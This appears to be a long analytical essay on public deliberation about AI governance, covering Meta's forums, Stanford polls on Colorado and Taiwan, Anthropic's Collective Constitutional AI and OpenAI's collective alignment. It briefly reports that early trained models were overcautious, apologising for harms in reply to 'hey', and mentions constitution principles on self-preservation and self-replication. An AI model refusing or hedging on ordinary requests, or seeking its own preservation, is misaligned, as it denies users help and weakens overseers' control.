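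Meta said in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) that its purpose was to learn how people would like its models to behave, and to inform future products and policies. The 38 proposals fit that purpose, covering twelve questions such as which sources a chatbot should use, whether it may be offensive and whether it should seem human. None of the questions is about whether a company may use conversations to sell advertising, what it owes the people whose writing its models learn from, or who is liable when a chatbot gives harmful advice. Participants mentioned job losses among the risks of AI, but no proposal was about jobs. The Belgian panel had a similar problem, though its members could write about work and taxes.

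Some proposals also include a benefit in their wording but not the matching drawback. Participants rated whether chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience", and whether they should get users to express their deepest thoughts and feelings "to offer the greatest potential support". The second proposal received 71% in Brazil, and might have received less if it had mentioned storing those feelings on a company's servers. The briefing included arguments on both sides, which limits the effect of the wording but probably doesn't remove it.

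Meta also chose the countries, and opinion varied widely between them. After the 2023 forum, 65% of Brazilian participants but only 32% of German participants supported using people's online activity to personalise a chatbot. Chang and colleagues are right to report the countries separately. Summaries for the public are less careful. In *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta writes that the public in the five regions broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI". This finding favours Meta, which builds personalised products, and a different choice of five countries might not have produced it.

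However, Meta also got answers it might not have wanted. Participants turned against the unannounced use of their conversations, and in 2025 three quarters of Americans opposed letting companies decide how people use AI glasses in private. Meta reported the 2023 result fairly. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) includes both the majority's support for using past conversations and the condition that people be informed. Sponsorship seems to have affected the range of questions much more than the answers.

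The safeguards also mostly protect the answers from bias. An advisory committee vets the briefing materials, experts with competing views answer questions, and Stanford analyses the data and publishes the results. For the industry forum, outside organisations including the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing for balance, and some supplied speakers. The software may be a weak point, since one in five Americans in the wearables forum agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may have been referring only to a prompt to consider the other side, but somebody should check the transcripts.

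Since the 2024 forum, Stanford and Meta have also promised to tell participants what became of their input, to disclose more about how Meta uses the results, and to support independent researchers who evaluate the data. Meta's most prominent example so far comes from an earlier forum on harassment in virtual reality, which it says contributed directly to a tool that automatically mutes abusive speech. This is evidence of influence, but it comes only from Meta's own account. Comparing Meta's chatbots before and after the 2023 forum, on a point like the right to delete past conversations, would give stronger evidence.

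Neither these measures nor having six sponsors instead of one lets anyone outside the industry put a question on the agenda. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the industry forum's questions as ones the AI industry is considering, and all six companies have an interest in people using agents. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, advised on the forum. Letting it or a consumer group write a quarter of the proposals would show whether participants care as much about advertising, liability or jobs as about the features the companies asked them to rate.

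## Deliberative polls on AI law and public policy

Whether a law will stop landlords' software from discriminating has a right answer, unlike most questions about what people want from AI glasses. The diversity-beats-ability theorem therefore fits legislation better than product features, at least among people who want the same things from a law. But legislation is also harder for participants to judge, because they have to predict how companies, courts and officials will react to it.

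Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has helped run deliberative polls of this kind in the United States and Taiwan.

### The law the Americans discussed

The American poll took place in October 2025 and dealt with the proposals in Colorado's 2024 consumer AI law. The law mainly covered predictive systems, which help a bank decide on a loan or a landlord choose a tenant, rather than chatbots, so experience with ChatGPT is little help in judging it.

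The law required both developers and deployers (companies that use the systems) to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Unless someone proved otherwise, it presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, assessed the system's impact and notified consumers, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024). Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) adds that deployers had to tell people before using a high-risk system to make an important decision about them, and to explain the decision afterwards. According to Consumer Reports (2025), which supported the law, people could ask for a human review of a decision that went against them, and businesses with fewer than 50 employees did not have to assess risks.

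None of this was in force when people deliberated. The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, according to a Future of Privacy Forum brief for legislators. But in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) warned of "unintended and problematic consequences" and recommended a year's delay if legislators could not fix the law in time. Legislators tried to fix it in August 2025 but failed, largely because they could not agree on how much liability developers and deployers should bear for discriminatory decisions, Governing reports. They then postponed the law to June 2026 but left its main duties unchanged, according to Hudson Cook's *Colorado Special Session Update*.

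The governor convened a working group to revise the law in the same month as the poll, and the legislature replaced the law in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* describes the new law as narrower and based on transparency, without the old requirements for managing risks. Colorado will therefore probably never provide evidence of whether impact assessments would have reduced discrimination. The new law keeps a right to human review, so the state may still provide evidence of what that review achieves.

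### The National Deliberation on AI Policies

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab recruited 202 participants across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers. The lab's summary, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, does not include data on changes of opinion or knowledge scores, and refers readers to a final report. On its own, the summary cannot show whether participants ended up for or against any part of the law, or whether they understood it better.

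The separate Colorado control group strengthens the design, because Coloradans had just lived through a public dispute about the law, which could have changed their opinions even without deliberation.

Siu (2025), the lab's associate director, argues in *Let the Public Govern AI* that companies can draw on "the wisdom of diverse groups", and is certain that "deliberation makes people more informed and better equipped to weigh competing tradeoffs". The knowledge scores from Meta's forums partly support the claim that people become more informed. But weighing trade-offs in a law also requires some idea of how large each effect would be, which a test of terminology doesn't measure.

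### One provision in three parts

Participants discussed consumer rights, including the right to human review. Someone who supports this right may be relying on a fact, a prediction and a value judgment at once.

The factual premise is that the systems make mistakes and can be biased. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, says this in a statement reproduced in a New Mexico Legislature document. An audit can test the premise for a particular system by having qualified people decide a sample of cases again and comparing error rates across groups. The premise could hold for software that screens job applicants but not for software that sorts insurance claims.

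The prediction is that review would correct enough of these mistakes. Suppose a letting company's software refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Let W be the number wrongly refused, a the share of them who appeal, and c the share of those appeals that succeed. Let R be the number rightly refused, b the share of them who appeal, and d the share of those appeals that succeed by mistake. The net number of mistakes that review removes is

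W·a·c − R·b·d.

If 40% of the 100 people wrongly refused appeal and half of them succeed, review corrects 20 mistakes. If 10% of the other 900 also appeal and a tenth of them succeed, review adds nine mistakes, for a net gain of 11 from 130 reviews. If the notice is so confusing that only 16% of the wrongly refused appeal, review corrects eight mistakes and still adds nine, so the company becomes slightly less accurate. These figures are invented, but they show that the effect of the right to appeal depends on details such as the wording of the notice.

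Whether a net gain of 11 justifies 130 reviews is a value judgment. One person may think that is too many reviews, while another may think anyone refused a home deserves to have a human consider the case, even if the answer never changes. More data on error rates would not settle this disagreement.

| Part | Claim | Evidence that would help | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The software wrongly refuses some people, and some groups more than others | Audits of particular systems | Auditors with access to the data, and participants who have read a fair summary of the audits |
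| Prediction | Human review will correct more mistakes than it adds, at a reasonable cost | Appeals and their outcomes once the right exists | People who handle appeals, and for the appeal rate, people who might make one |
| Value | A person refused a home or a job deserves a hearing by a human being | Informed people's ratings, which show how widely they share the view | Anyone who understands what the hearing costs and how often it helps |

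### Who was equipped to judge?

Nearly all the participants were competent to make the value judgment, provided that the briefing told them what review would cost. They could also contribute to the prediction. Renters and job seekers know whether they would understand a notice and bother to appeal, so they can help estimate a in the formula. An engineer who has never had trouble finding a flat may well overestimate it. A personnel manager would know more about how carefully a reviewer reads the fortieth file of the day. A random sample will include some people with each kind of experience, but the other participants have to hear and believe them.

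Few participants would have been able to judge how the law would affect business. Weiser feared that it would put Colorado at a competitive disadvantage, while Consumer Reports maintained that it minimised the burden on companies. Both were predicting firms' costs and choices. Two months earlier, the legislature had also failed to resolve the dispute over liability. Laypeople can learn why the two sides disagree in a weekend, but they probably can't work out which side is right in that time.

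A single rating of the provision would combine all these judgments. A participant who rates human review 9 out of 10 may expect it to correct most mistakes or may just want a human to listen. Only the first reason is a prediction that could turn out wrong. Organisers could separately ask participants to estimate how many of 100 wrongly refused applicants would get the decision reversed. Colorado's new law offers a chance to check such estimates because it lets people request "meaningful human review" after an adverse decision and correct false personal data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill.

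### Taiwan's poll on false information

Taiwan held its poll on March 23, 2024. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, 447 people met online in small groups to discuss how AI could help against false information, deepfakes and forged media. The Ministry of Digital Affairs ran the poll with Stanford and a Taiwanese university. One of the four questions was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms or government supervision. The other three were about how platforms should use AI to analyse threats, help users and raise standards, which presupposes that platforms should use AI for this.

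Participants supported obligations for platforms by large majorities. The Japanese wiki page *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している* quotes the ministry's figures.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should heavily fine large platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |

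Most participants evidently saw no need to choose between responsible platforms and a strict government. Support fell only slightly, by about 14 and 20 people if all 447 answered, although the title of the wiki page emphasizes the fall. A net loss of 14 is statistically significant only if no more than about 50 people changed sides in total, and a loss of 20 only if no more than about 100 did. Otherwise, people changing their minds in both directions could easily produce such a difference by chance.

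The sample included unusually many people who knew the problem from their work. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time of the poll, says in a conversation transcribed on SayIt that more than 100 of the roughly 450 participants were media practitioners. Landemore's argument for extra seats when organisers know the topic in advance supports such a sample. If the organisers spread 100 practitioners at random over groups of ten, about 92% of the groups had at least one. A teacher or shopkeeper in one of those groups could then ask a practitioner how a newsroom checks a suspicious video.

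The practitioners were well equipped to judge factual claims about forged media, but less so to predict whether a company facing a fine would simply remove more forgeries or also delete genuine videos to be safe. They may also have had a reason to favour strict rules, since news organisations compete with platforms for readers and advertising. That motive can't explain the majorities, however, because even if 100 practitioners all supported making platforms responsible, about 81% of the other participants must have done so too.

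Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs also invited AI companies, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, to exchange opinions (*The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*). The companies know more than the public about what detecting forgeries costs, and also have an interest in avoiding fines.

### What 52 Coloradans can tell us

Even a perfect random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of up to 13.6 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the 202 Americans and 4.6 for the 447 Taiwanese. If 60% of the Coloradans supported a provision, support among all informed Coloradans could plausibly be between 47% and 73%. Support of 80% would be much stronger evidence of majority support, because the range would start at about 69%.

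An ordinary survey gives more precise figures but measures opinions without deliberation. KUNC's *Majority of Coloradans dislike AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 1,400 registered voters, with a margin of error of 2.63 points. It found that 81% of people under 45 disliked AI, compared with 49% of those over 65. If 25 of the deliberative poll's 52 participants were under 45 and ten were over 65, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be about 35 points. The deliberative poll could therefore fail to detect a 32-point gap like the one in the survey.

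Changes of opinion are also hard to detect. Suppose the changes in individual ratings on the scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 3. To be statistically significant, the average change among the 52 participants would have to differ from that of their 67 controls by about

1.96 × 3 × √(1/52 + 1/67) ≈ 1.1 points.

For the national groups, the threshold would be about 0.55. An effect as large as the 1.15-point one among Brazilians in Meta's 2023 forum would barely be significant in Colorado.

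These calculations treat the participants as independent, but people in the same group hear the same arguments. If each group had ten people and opinions within a group had a correlation of only 0.05, the 52 participants would provide about as much information as 52 / (1 + 9 × 0.05) ≈ 36 independent people, and the margin of error would be about 16 points. The Colorado sample can therefore detect a very large majority or a dramatic change, but not a modest difference between Colorado and the rest of the country.

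### The checklist applied to both polls

Two entries for the American poll remain open, because they depend on ratings and knowledge scores that the lab's summary leaves out.

| Requirement | United States, 2025 | Taiwan, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Open: depends on the ratings and the reasons for opposition | Partly met: large majorities on platforms' duties, but possibly for different reasons |
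| More than two answers | Partly met: several legal proposals, no joint drafting | Partly met: several policy options, no joint drafting |
| Capability condition | Open: depends on what participants knew about predictive systems and the law | Partly met at best: over 100 media practitioners, who knew more about forgeries than about the effects of fines |
| Diversity condition | Partly met: a public sample, but backgrounds are only indirect evidence of approaches | Partly met: a public sample with many practitioners |
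| Pool-size condition | Partly met: 202 people nationally, only 52 from Colorado | Partly met: 447 people, small discussion groups |
| Aggregation condition | Not met: the format collects individual opinions | Not met: the same |

Stanford's software carries some ideas from one group to another. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a method that combines similar questions from different groups so that experts can answer them minutes later. The software can also privately offer a quiet participant an argument the group has hardly discussed. Both features may help people notice what they have overlooked, but neither lets a participant rewrite a provision and pass it on.

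The lack of human moderators may matter less than expected. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to deliberate in person, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three settings. This is reassuring about the software, but it doesn't show that deliberation makes predictions more accurate, since people can shift just as far towards a mistaken prediction.

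The governor's working group in Colorado came closer to a relay search. Business and technology groups often opposed civil-rights and labour groups, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). They met behind closed doors, worked through their disagreements on liability, appeals and definitions, and unanimously supported a new framework. The legislature adopted several of their recommendations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*. The group combined several kinds of expertise and, unlike participants in the poll, could change the proposal. But its members represented organisations with conflicting interests, so their unanimity may reflect a bargain rather than a shared belief that the new law would work best.

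## Collective Constitutional AI and other online voting exercises

Polis, an online voting platform, lets participants add their own proposals, which a deliberative poll doesn't. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. They then trained a chatbot on the answers.

Anthropic already trained its chatbot, Claude, on a list of written principles that it calls a constitution. In this method, Constitutional AI, a grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Anthropic's employees had compiled the list, partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment replaced their list with one from the public.

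### From 1,002 people to 1,127 statements

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had a survey company recruit 1,002 adults to match the American population in age, gender, income and geography. They could not match the sample by race because the company's tools did not track it.

To pass the screening, people had to have discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with family or friends in the last month and read news about it in the last four months. In pilot tests without this filter, participants had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter probably also excluded many people who had heard of ChatGPT, since someone can hear of it without discussing it or reading about it.

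Participants received very little information. They read on a web page that AI researchers would use the results to train a chatbot and wanted it to behave in line with the public's values. The page also included answers to some frequently asked questions. Participants did not question experts, talk to one another, or see examples of how a chatbot might respond under different rules. Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion and examples in future.

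The organisers put 21 "seed statements" on Polis as examples of suitable rules. Seven came from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on these and on each other's statements, and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each. They may have divided by the number of statements (1,127) instead, which does give 34, or the vote total may include votes from people they later removed as invalid.

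### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements by criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything irrelevant or technically impossible, and it reworded some statements instead of deleting them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." Moderation left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

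One of the deleted statements was "The AI should report illegal activity". The moderators reasoned that changing a constitution could not give the model a way to report anything. That was sensible in 2023, but AI agents can now send messages, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a practical question.

The organisers then ranked the 275 statements by a Polis score for agreement across opinion groups. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas from the public. The cut-off score was 0.723, above the median of 0.70, so they left out more than half of the statements.

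Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. The organisers turned each statement into an instruction for the grader, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution.

### How Polis scores agreement

In this experiment, Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups. For each group, the score estimates the probability that a random member agrees with a statement, and then it multiplies the estimates. If A is the number of "agree" votes in a group and N the number of all its votes on the statement, including passes, the score for two groups is

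(A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2).

The added 1 and 2 set each group's estimate to one half when nobody has voted, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains. They barely change the estimate once there are many votes.

Suppose a participant writes, "The AI should always name a source for its answers." In group 1, 69 of 80 voters agree, and in group 2, 35 of 40 do. The estimates are 70/82 = 0.854 and 36/42 = 0.857. Their product is 0.732, so the statement just passes the cut-off of 0.723.

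If 78 people in group 1 and 28 in group 2 had agreed, the statement would have had two more supporters overall, but its score would have been only 0.665 because the formula penalises uneven splits. The Computational Democracy Project designed it this way to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", in which large groups override a small one. With two groups of any size, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to pass, or more in one if it has less in the other.

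This protects minorities, but the formula counts only votes. Suppose three librarians disagree with the statement because they have seen chatbots invent books when asked for a source. They are right that the rule is risky, but their reason has no effect on the score, and the other voters never hear it. One of them submits a better rule: "The AI should name a source only if it can check that the source exists." Many voters don't see the point of the condition and pass.

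| Statement | Agree in group 1 (80 votes) | Agree in group 2 (40 votes) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name a source | 69 | 35 | 0.732 | Passes |
| Name a source only if the AI can check that it exists | 50 | 25 | 0.385 | Fails |

These invented votes show how a better rule can lose to a worse one when few people know why it is better. A pass counts as a vote but not as agreement, so a statement that takes unusual knowledge to judge starts at a disadvantage.

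Vague statements have an advantage because few people object to them. The public constitution includes, for example, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) recommends looking for high approval on the salient parts of a discussion, because statements that nearly everybody approves of may be less relevant. Huang and colleagues did not weight the statements by importance, and they acknowledge that some probably mattered more to people than others.

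The score also depends on how the software draws the groups. If agreement is 85% in every group, two groups give a score of 0.72 and three give 0.61, even though the votes are the same. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, criticises Polis for filling in missing votes with the average vote when it draws the groups, which attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. In the 2023 experiment, participants voted on at most about 14% of the final statements on average, so the software had to fill in at least about 86% of the table to sort people into groups, though it calculated the score from real votes only.

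Finally, many statements near the cut-off of 0.723 could have fallen on the other side of it if other people had happened to vote on them. The average statement had at most 139 votes, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. With 85% agreement in both groups, the margin of error for the score is about 0.10.

### New answers, but no relay

This format is better than any of the others for finding candidate answers. If one person in a hundred has the experience needed to spot a certain flaw, a panel of 60 may well include none, while a sample of 1,002 will include about ten. Each of them can submit a statement without speaking up in a group or persuading a moderator.

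However, Grossi notes that statements on Polis are independent pieces of text. Other software, such as LiquidFeedback, lets a participant link an idea to an earlier one to improve it. On Polis, a participant can read a statement and submit a better version, but the original stays in the vote, and nobody has to choose between the two. Someone who sees one version may never see the other. The moderators might delete a small improvement as a duplicate.

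The submitted statements suggest that people often repeated one another. Huang and colleagues list six statements, written by participants or supplied as seeds, that the AI should not harm people, and thirteen about accuracy and honesty. A few look like extensions of others. For example, one is that the AI should be kind, and another is that it should be kind, honest and helpful. Whoever wrote the longer one may have built on the shorter one or had a similar thought independently.

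The organisers did most of the combining. For example, they merged three rules into one: a rule against racist or sexist remarks, one against encouraging racism, and one against discrimination by race or sexual preference. The participants had voted on the three original rules but not on the merged one. In a relay search, the members would have done the combining.

The final list contains conflicts that a drafting group would probably have noticed:

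- One principle asks for responses that go along with a conversation "without filter", while another forbids advice on breaking the law.
- One favours responses that acknowledge more than one correct answer, which is bad advice for arithmetic.
- One asks for information that reflects all sides of a situation, while another asks for responses grounded in facts. On whether the moon landing was faked, a model can't give both principles equal weight.

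Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model, and that these trade-offs need much more human input. Each principle may have been reasonable by itself, but somebody had to work out how the principles fit together. The Polis procedure is more like the majority vote in the hospital example than like taking turns on a draft.

A small change to the procedure would let participants build on each other's statements to some extent. They could mark a new statement as an amendment to an old one. The software could then ask a sample of voters to read both versions, with the author's reason for the change, and choose between them.

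### How the public's list differs from Anthropic's

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both lists and estimates that about half of their concepts and values overlap. Compared with Anthropic's list, the public list puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

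Some of the overlap between the public constitution and Anthropic's comes from the seed statements. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the public constitution, alone or merged with others, and five of those nine were based on Anthropic's own principles. As an example of a public principle similar to its own, Anthropic quotes one about respect for the human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment. The organisers had written that statement as a seed, inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants could have rejected it, so their approval is some evidence that they agreed with it, but they didn't come up with it independently.

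The seeds competed with other people's statements for places in the constitution, and nine were included. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made a material difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. They may be right about the seeds' influence on what other people wrote.

None of the eight seeds that the organisers had marked as potentially controversial reached the final list in recognisable form. They included statements that the AI should support democracy, protect free speech and respect non-Western perspectives. The groups disagreed about two others, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other the reverse. The public constitution therefore gives no guidance on some of the questions where a developer most needs it.

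Anthropic's list also covers dangers that the public hardly mentioned. More than a dozen of its principles concern an AI's own interests, its power or its risk to humanity, and one mentions self-preservation and self-replication. The public's principles include a few on controlling or threatening humans, and one against being jealous of them. Anthropic's employees, however, had written nothing specifically about accessibility. Each group found something the other had missed, which supports mixing developers and laypeople more than choosing one group over the other.

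### Does a better model mean better judgment?

The organisers trained one model on the public constitution and another, which they call the Standard model, on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the prompts.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
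| Helpfulness, rating by users | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rating by users | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Stereotype bias on nine social dimensions | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |

The user ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the harmlessness difference only just significant, while Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference. Huang and colleagues label the score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model the difference favours.

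The bias test gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype. It covers nine dimensions, including age, race, religion and disability. The public model showed less bias on all nine, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the difference "clear but small" and suggests that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result on disability.

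This is some evidence that the public's list was better than Anthropic's at reducing stereotyping, but little evidence that the public judged well. The participants did not predict which rules would reduce bias, and nobody asked them to aim for a good score on this test. Most of their principles state a goal and leave the means to the model. For example, "Choose the response that is most likely to promote good mental health" requires the grader, not the voters, to know what promotes mental health.

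The lower bias has other possible explanations. In a survey of political opinions, the public model declined to answer more often than the Standard model. If it was also more cautious in the bias test, it would have chosen fewer stereotypes without necessarily being fairer in ordinary use. The organisers trained only one model on each constitution, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between models trained on the same one. They also didn't test the principles one at a time.

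A fairer test of the public's judgment would compare several lists of equal length, written by members of the public, by Anthropic's employees and by specialists in disability and discrimination. The organisers would choose the goals and tests in advance and train several models on each list. They could also include a list of randomly chosen statements that had failed the cut-off. If models trained on those statements did as well as models trained on the statements that passed, the vote would have added little.

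Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution. They found examples in which the public model behaved as its constitution would suggest, such as explaining why the moon landing was real when the Standard model refused to answer. But they had chosen some prompts to bring out differences between the two models. The examples show that training a model on a constitution can affect its behaviour, but not whether the rules are good.

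### What the organisers decided, and why

Anthropic published a list of the judgment calls behind the experiment. Most of the organisers' reasons were about keeping the process manageable and making the training work.

| Decision | What the organisers did | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | American adults familiar with generative AI | One country was a manageable start, and the filter reduced confused submissions |
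| Platform | Chose Polis over All Our Ideas, on which people rank statements | Both organisations had worked with the Polis team before |
| Seed statements | Wrote 21 examples | Participants in pilots without examples proposed unsuitable statements |
| Length of the list | Stopped at 95 ideas | A list similar to Anthropic's was less likely to cause problems in training |
| Merging | Combined similar statements | Several people might submit one idea without seeing each other's versions, and it would then get extra weight |
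| Training prompts | Used the same prompts for both models | Only the constitutions should differ |

Anthropic later called the last decision "likely a mistake", because some public principles may have had no relevant prompts. A rule about people with disabilities can't influence training much if hardly any prompts concern them. Anthropic was also unsure about merging duplicates, since keeping them would have reflected majority opinion better.

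The first models were so cautious that they answered "hey" by apologising for harmful responses they had never given. The organisers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. This adjustment had a large effect on the models' behaviour and was unrelated to either constitution. Participants had voted for both helpful and harmless behaviour, but Anthropic's engineers decided how to balance the two.

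Anthropic published its data and reasons, so outsiders can check these choices, which they can't do for the panels' unpublished drafts. But publication gave participants no control over the choices. A simple way to give them some would have been to show them the merged list and ask them to approve or correct it.

### The checklist

| Requirement | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|
| Shared standard | Partly met: wide agreement on most statements, but conflict over individual freedom and the common good |
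| More than two answers | Partly met: participants could propose rules, but agree-or-disagree votes decided which survived |
| Capability condition | Not measured: screening for familiarity, no knowledge test and no check by outside specialists |
| Diversity condition | Partly met: many separate proposals on record, though authors had already seen other people's |
| Pool-size condition | Partly met: about 1,000 people, filtered for familiarity with AI, but no joint work on a text |
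| Aggregation condition | Not met: participants could not amend a statement, and the organisers did the merging |

The grade for the shared standard relies partly on a polarisation index, which is 1 minus the difference between the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes. The median was 0.25, the value for a statement with 80% agreement and 5% disagreement. That is high agreement, but many statements were so general that people with different aims could accept them. Huang and colleagues point out that people may agree on a principle and disagree on how to apply it.

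The list is therefore modest evidence of what Americans who follow AI want from a chatbot before discussing the rules or learning their drawbacks. It is better evidence of which rules they would accept than of which they consider most important.

### Ranking risks and polling the world

Also in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held an exercise in which members of the public ranked the risks of AI. OpenAI was then funding experiments with democratic ways of governing AI behaviour, according to its *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*.

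Unlike voting on separate statements, ranking prevents people from putting everything first. But a ranking of risks is harder to interpret. Someone may rank job losses above attacks with biological weapons because they think job losses are more likely or would do more damage, or because they want companies to address them first. Only the last reason is a preference. To use the ranking as evidence about risk, we would need separate estimates of how likely each harm is and how much damage it would do.

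The Collective Intelligence Project's newer programme, Global Dialogues, began with a pilot of 1,200 participants in 68 countries and eight languages. They answered 40 questions on topics such as values and cultural preferences, according to the organisation's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). The organisation says that an in-person deliberative poll costs one to two million dollars and that its pilot was 10 to 100 times cheaper than traditional methods.

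The lower cost lets the project repeat the exercise often and reach people whom American samples leave out. However, 1,200 people in 68 countries averages 18 per country, which gives a margin of error of about 23 percentage points for a typical country. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* explains that participants spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, an online discussion platform. Forty questions in an hour would leave 90 seconds for each, so the answers are closer to first reactions than to what people would say after a weekend of discussion.

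The project developed one later round, on AI agents, with the industry forum that Stanford runs. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that the amount of oversight people want often correlates with whether their society trusts institutions or technology more. This can help developers learn where users will expect more control, but it can't show how much oversight would prevent an agent's mistakes.

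### Has public input reached a deployed model?

Collective Constitutional AI has influenced Anthropic's released models on a small scale. Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024 with one added principle, which asks Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) says this principle came from the public process and that most of Claude's other principles were the same as in 2023. Anthropic chose this one principle from the public's 75.

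Anthropic also says that adding the principle lowered stereotype bias. The 2023 experiment can't establish this, because it replaced the whole constitution at once. The right test would compare versions of Claude 3 with and without the principle.

Anthropic has since rewritten the constitution. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) says the new version explains the reasons behind its principles, whereas earlier versions listed standalone rules. The disability principle in Claude 3 therefore does not prove that the 2023 vote still influences Claude.

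OpenAI has used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible responses to every prompt and explaining their choices. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

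Judging actual responses removes some of the vagueness of the Polis statements, because participants can see what a rule would do. But OpenAI supplied the responses, and participants judged them one prompt at a time, without weighing the effects of a general rule. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the participants' choices into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI said the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Model Spec, but it had not asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they meant.

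## Tests in which lay judgments can be scored

None of the organisers compared participants' conclusions with a known answer, and the knowledge questions in Meta's forums tested factual knowledge, not predictions. Two other kinds of research do allow judgments to be scored. In forecasting surveys, the public and specialists predict the same events, and researchers later check who was closer. In experiments on groups, people solve puzzles or estimate quantities, both alone and together.

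### The public, experts and superforecasters on AI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey that puts the same questions about AI to experts, members of the American public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks. The members of the public answered without deliberating. Most of them had been especially engaged participants in earlier studies, so they were probably keener than the average citizen, as are people who give up four days for a panel on AI.

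The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question was about the time horizon, a measure of AI progress published by the non-profit METR. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a large set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. For each AI model, it then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 80% horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 80%. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours should succeed at about four in five tasks that take a person three hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

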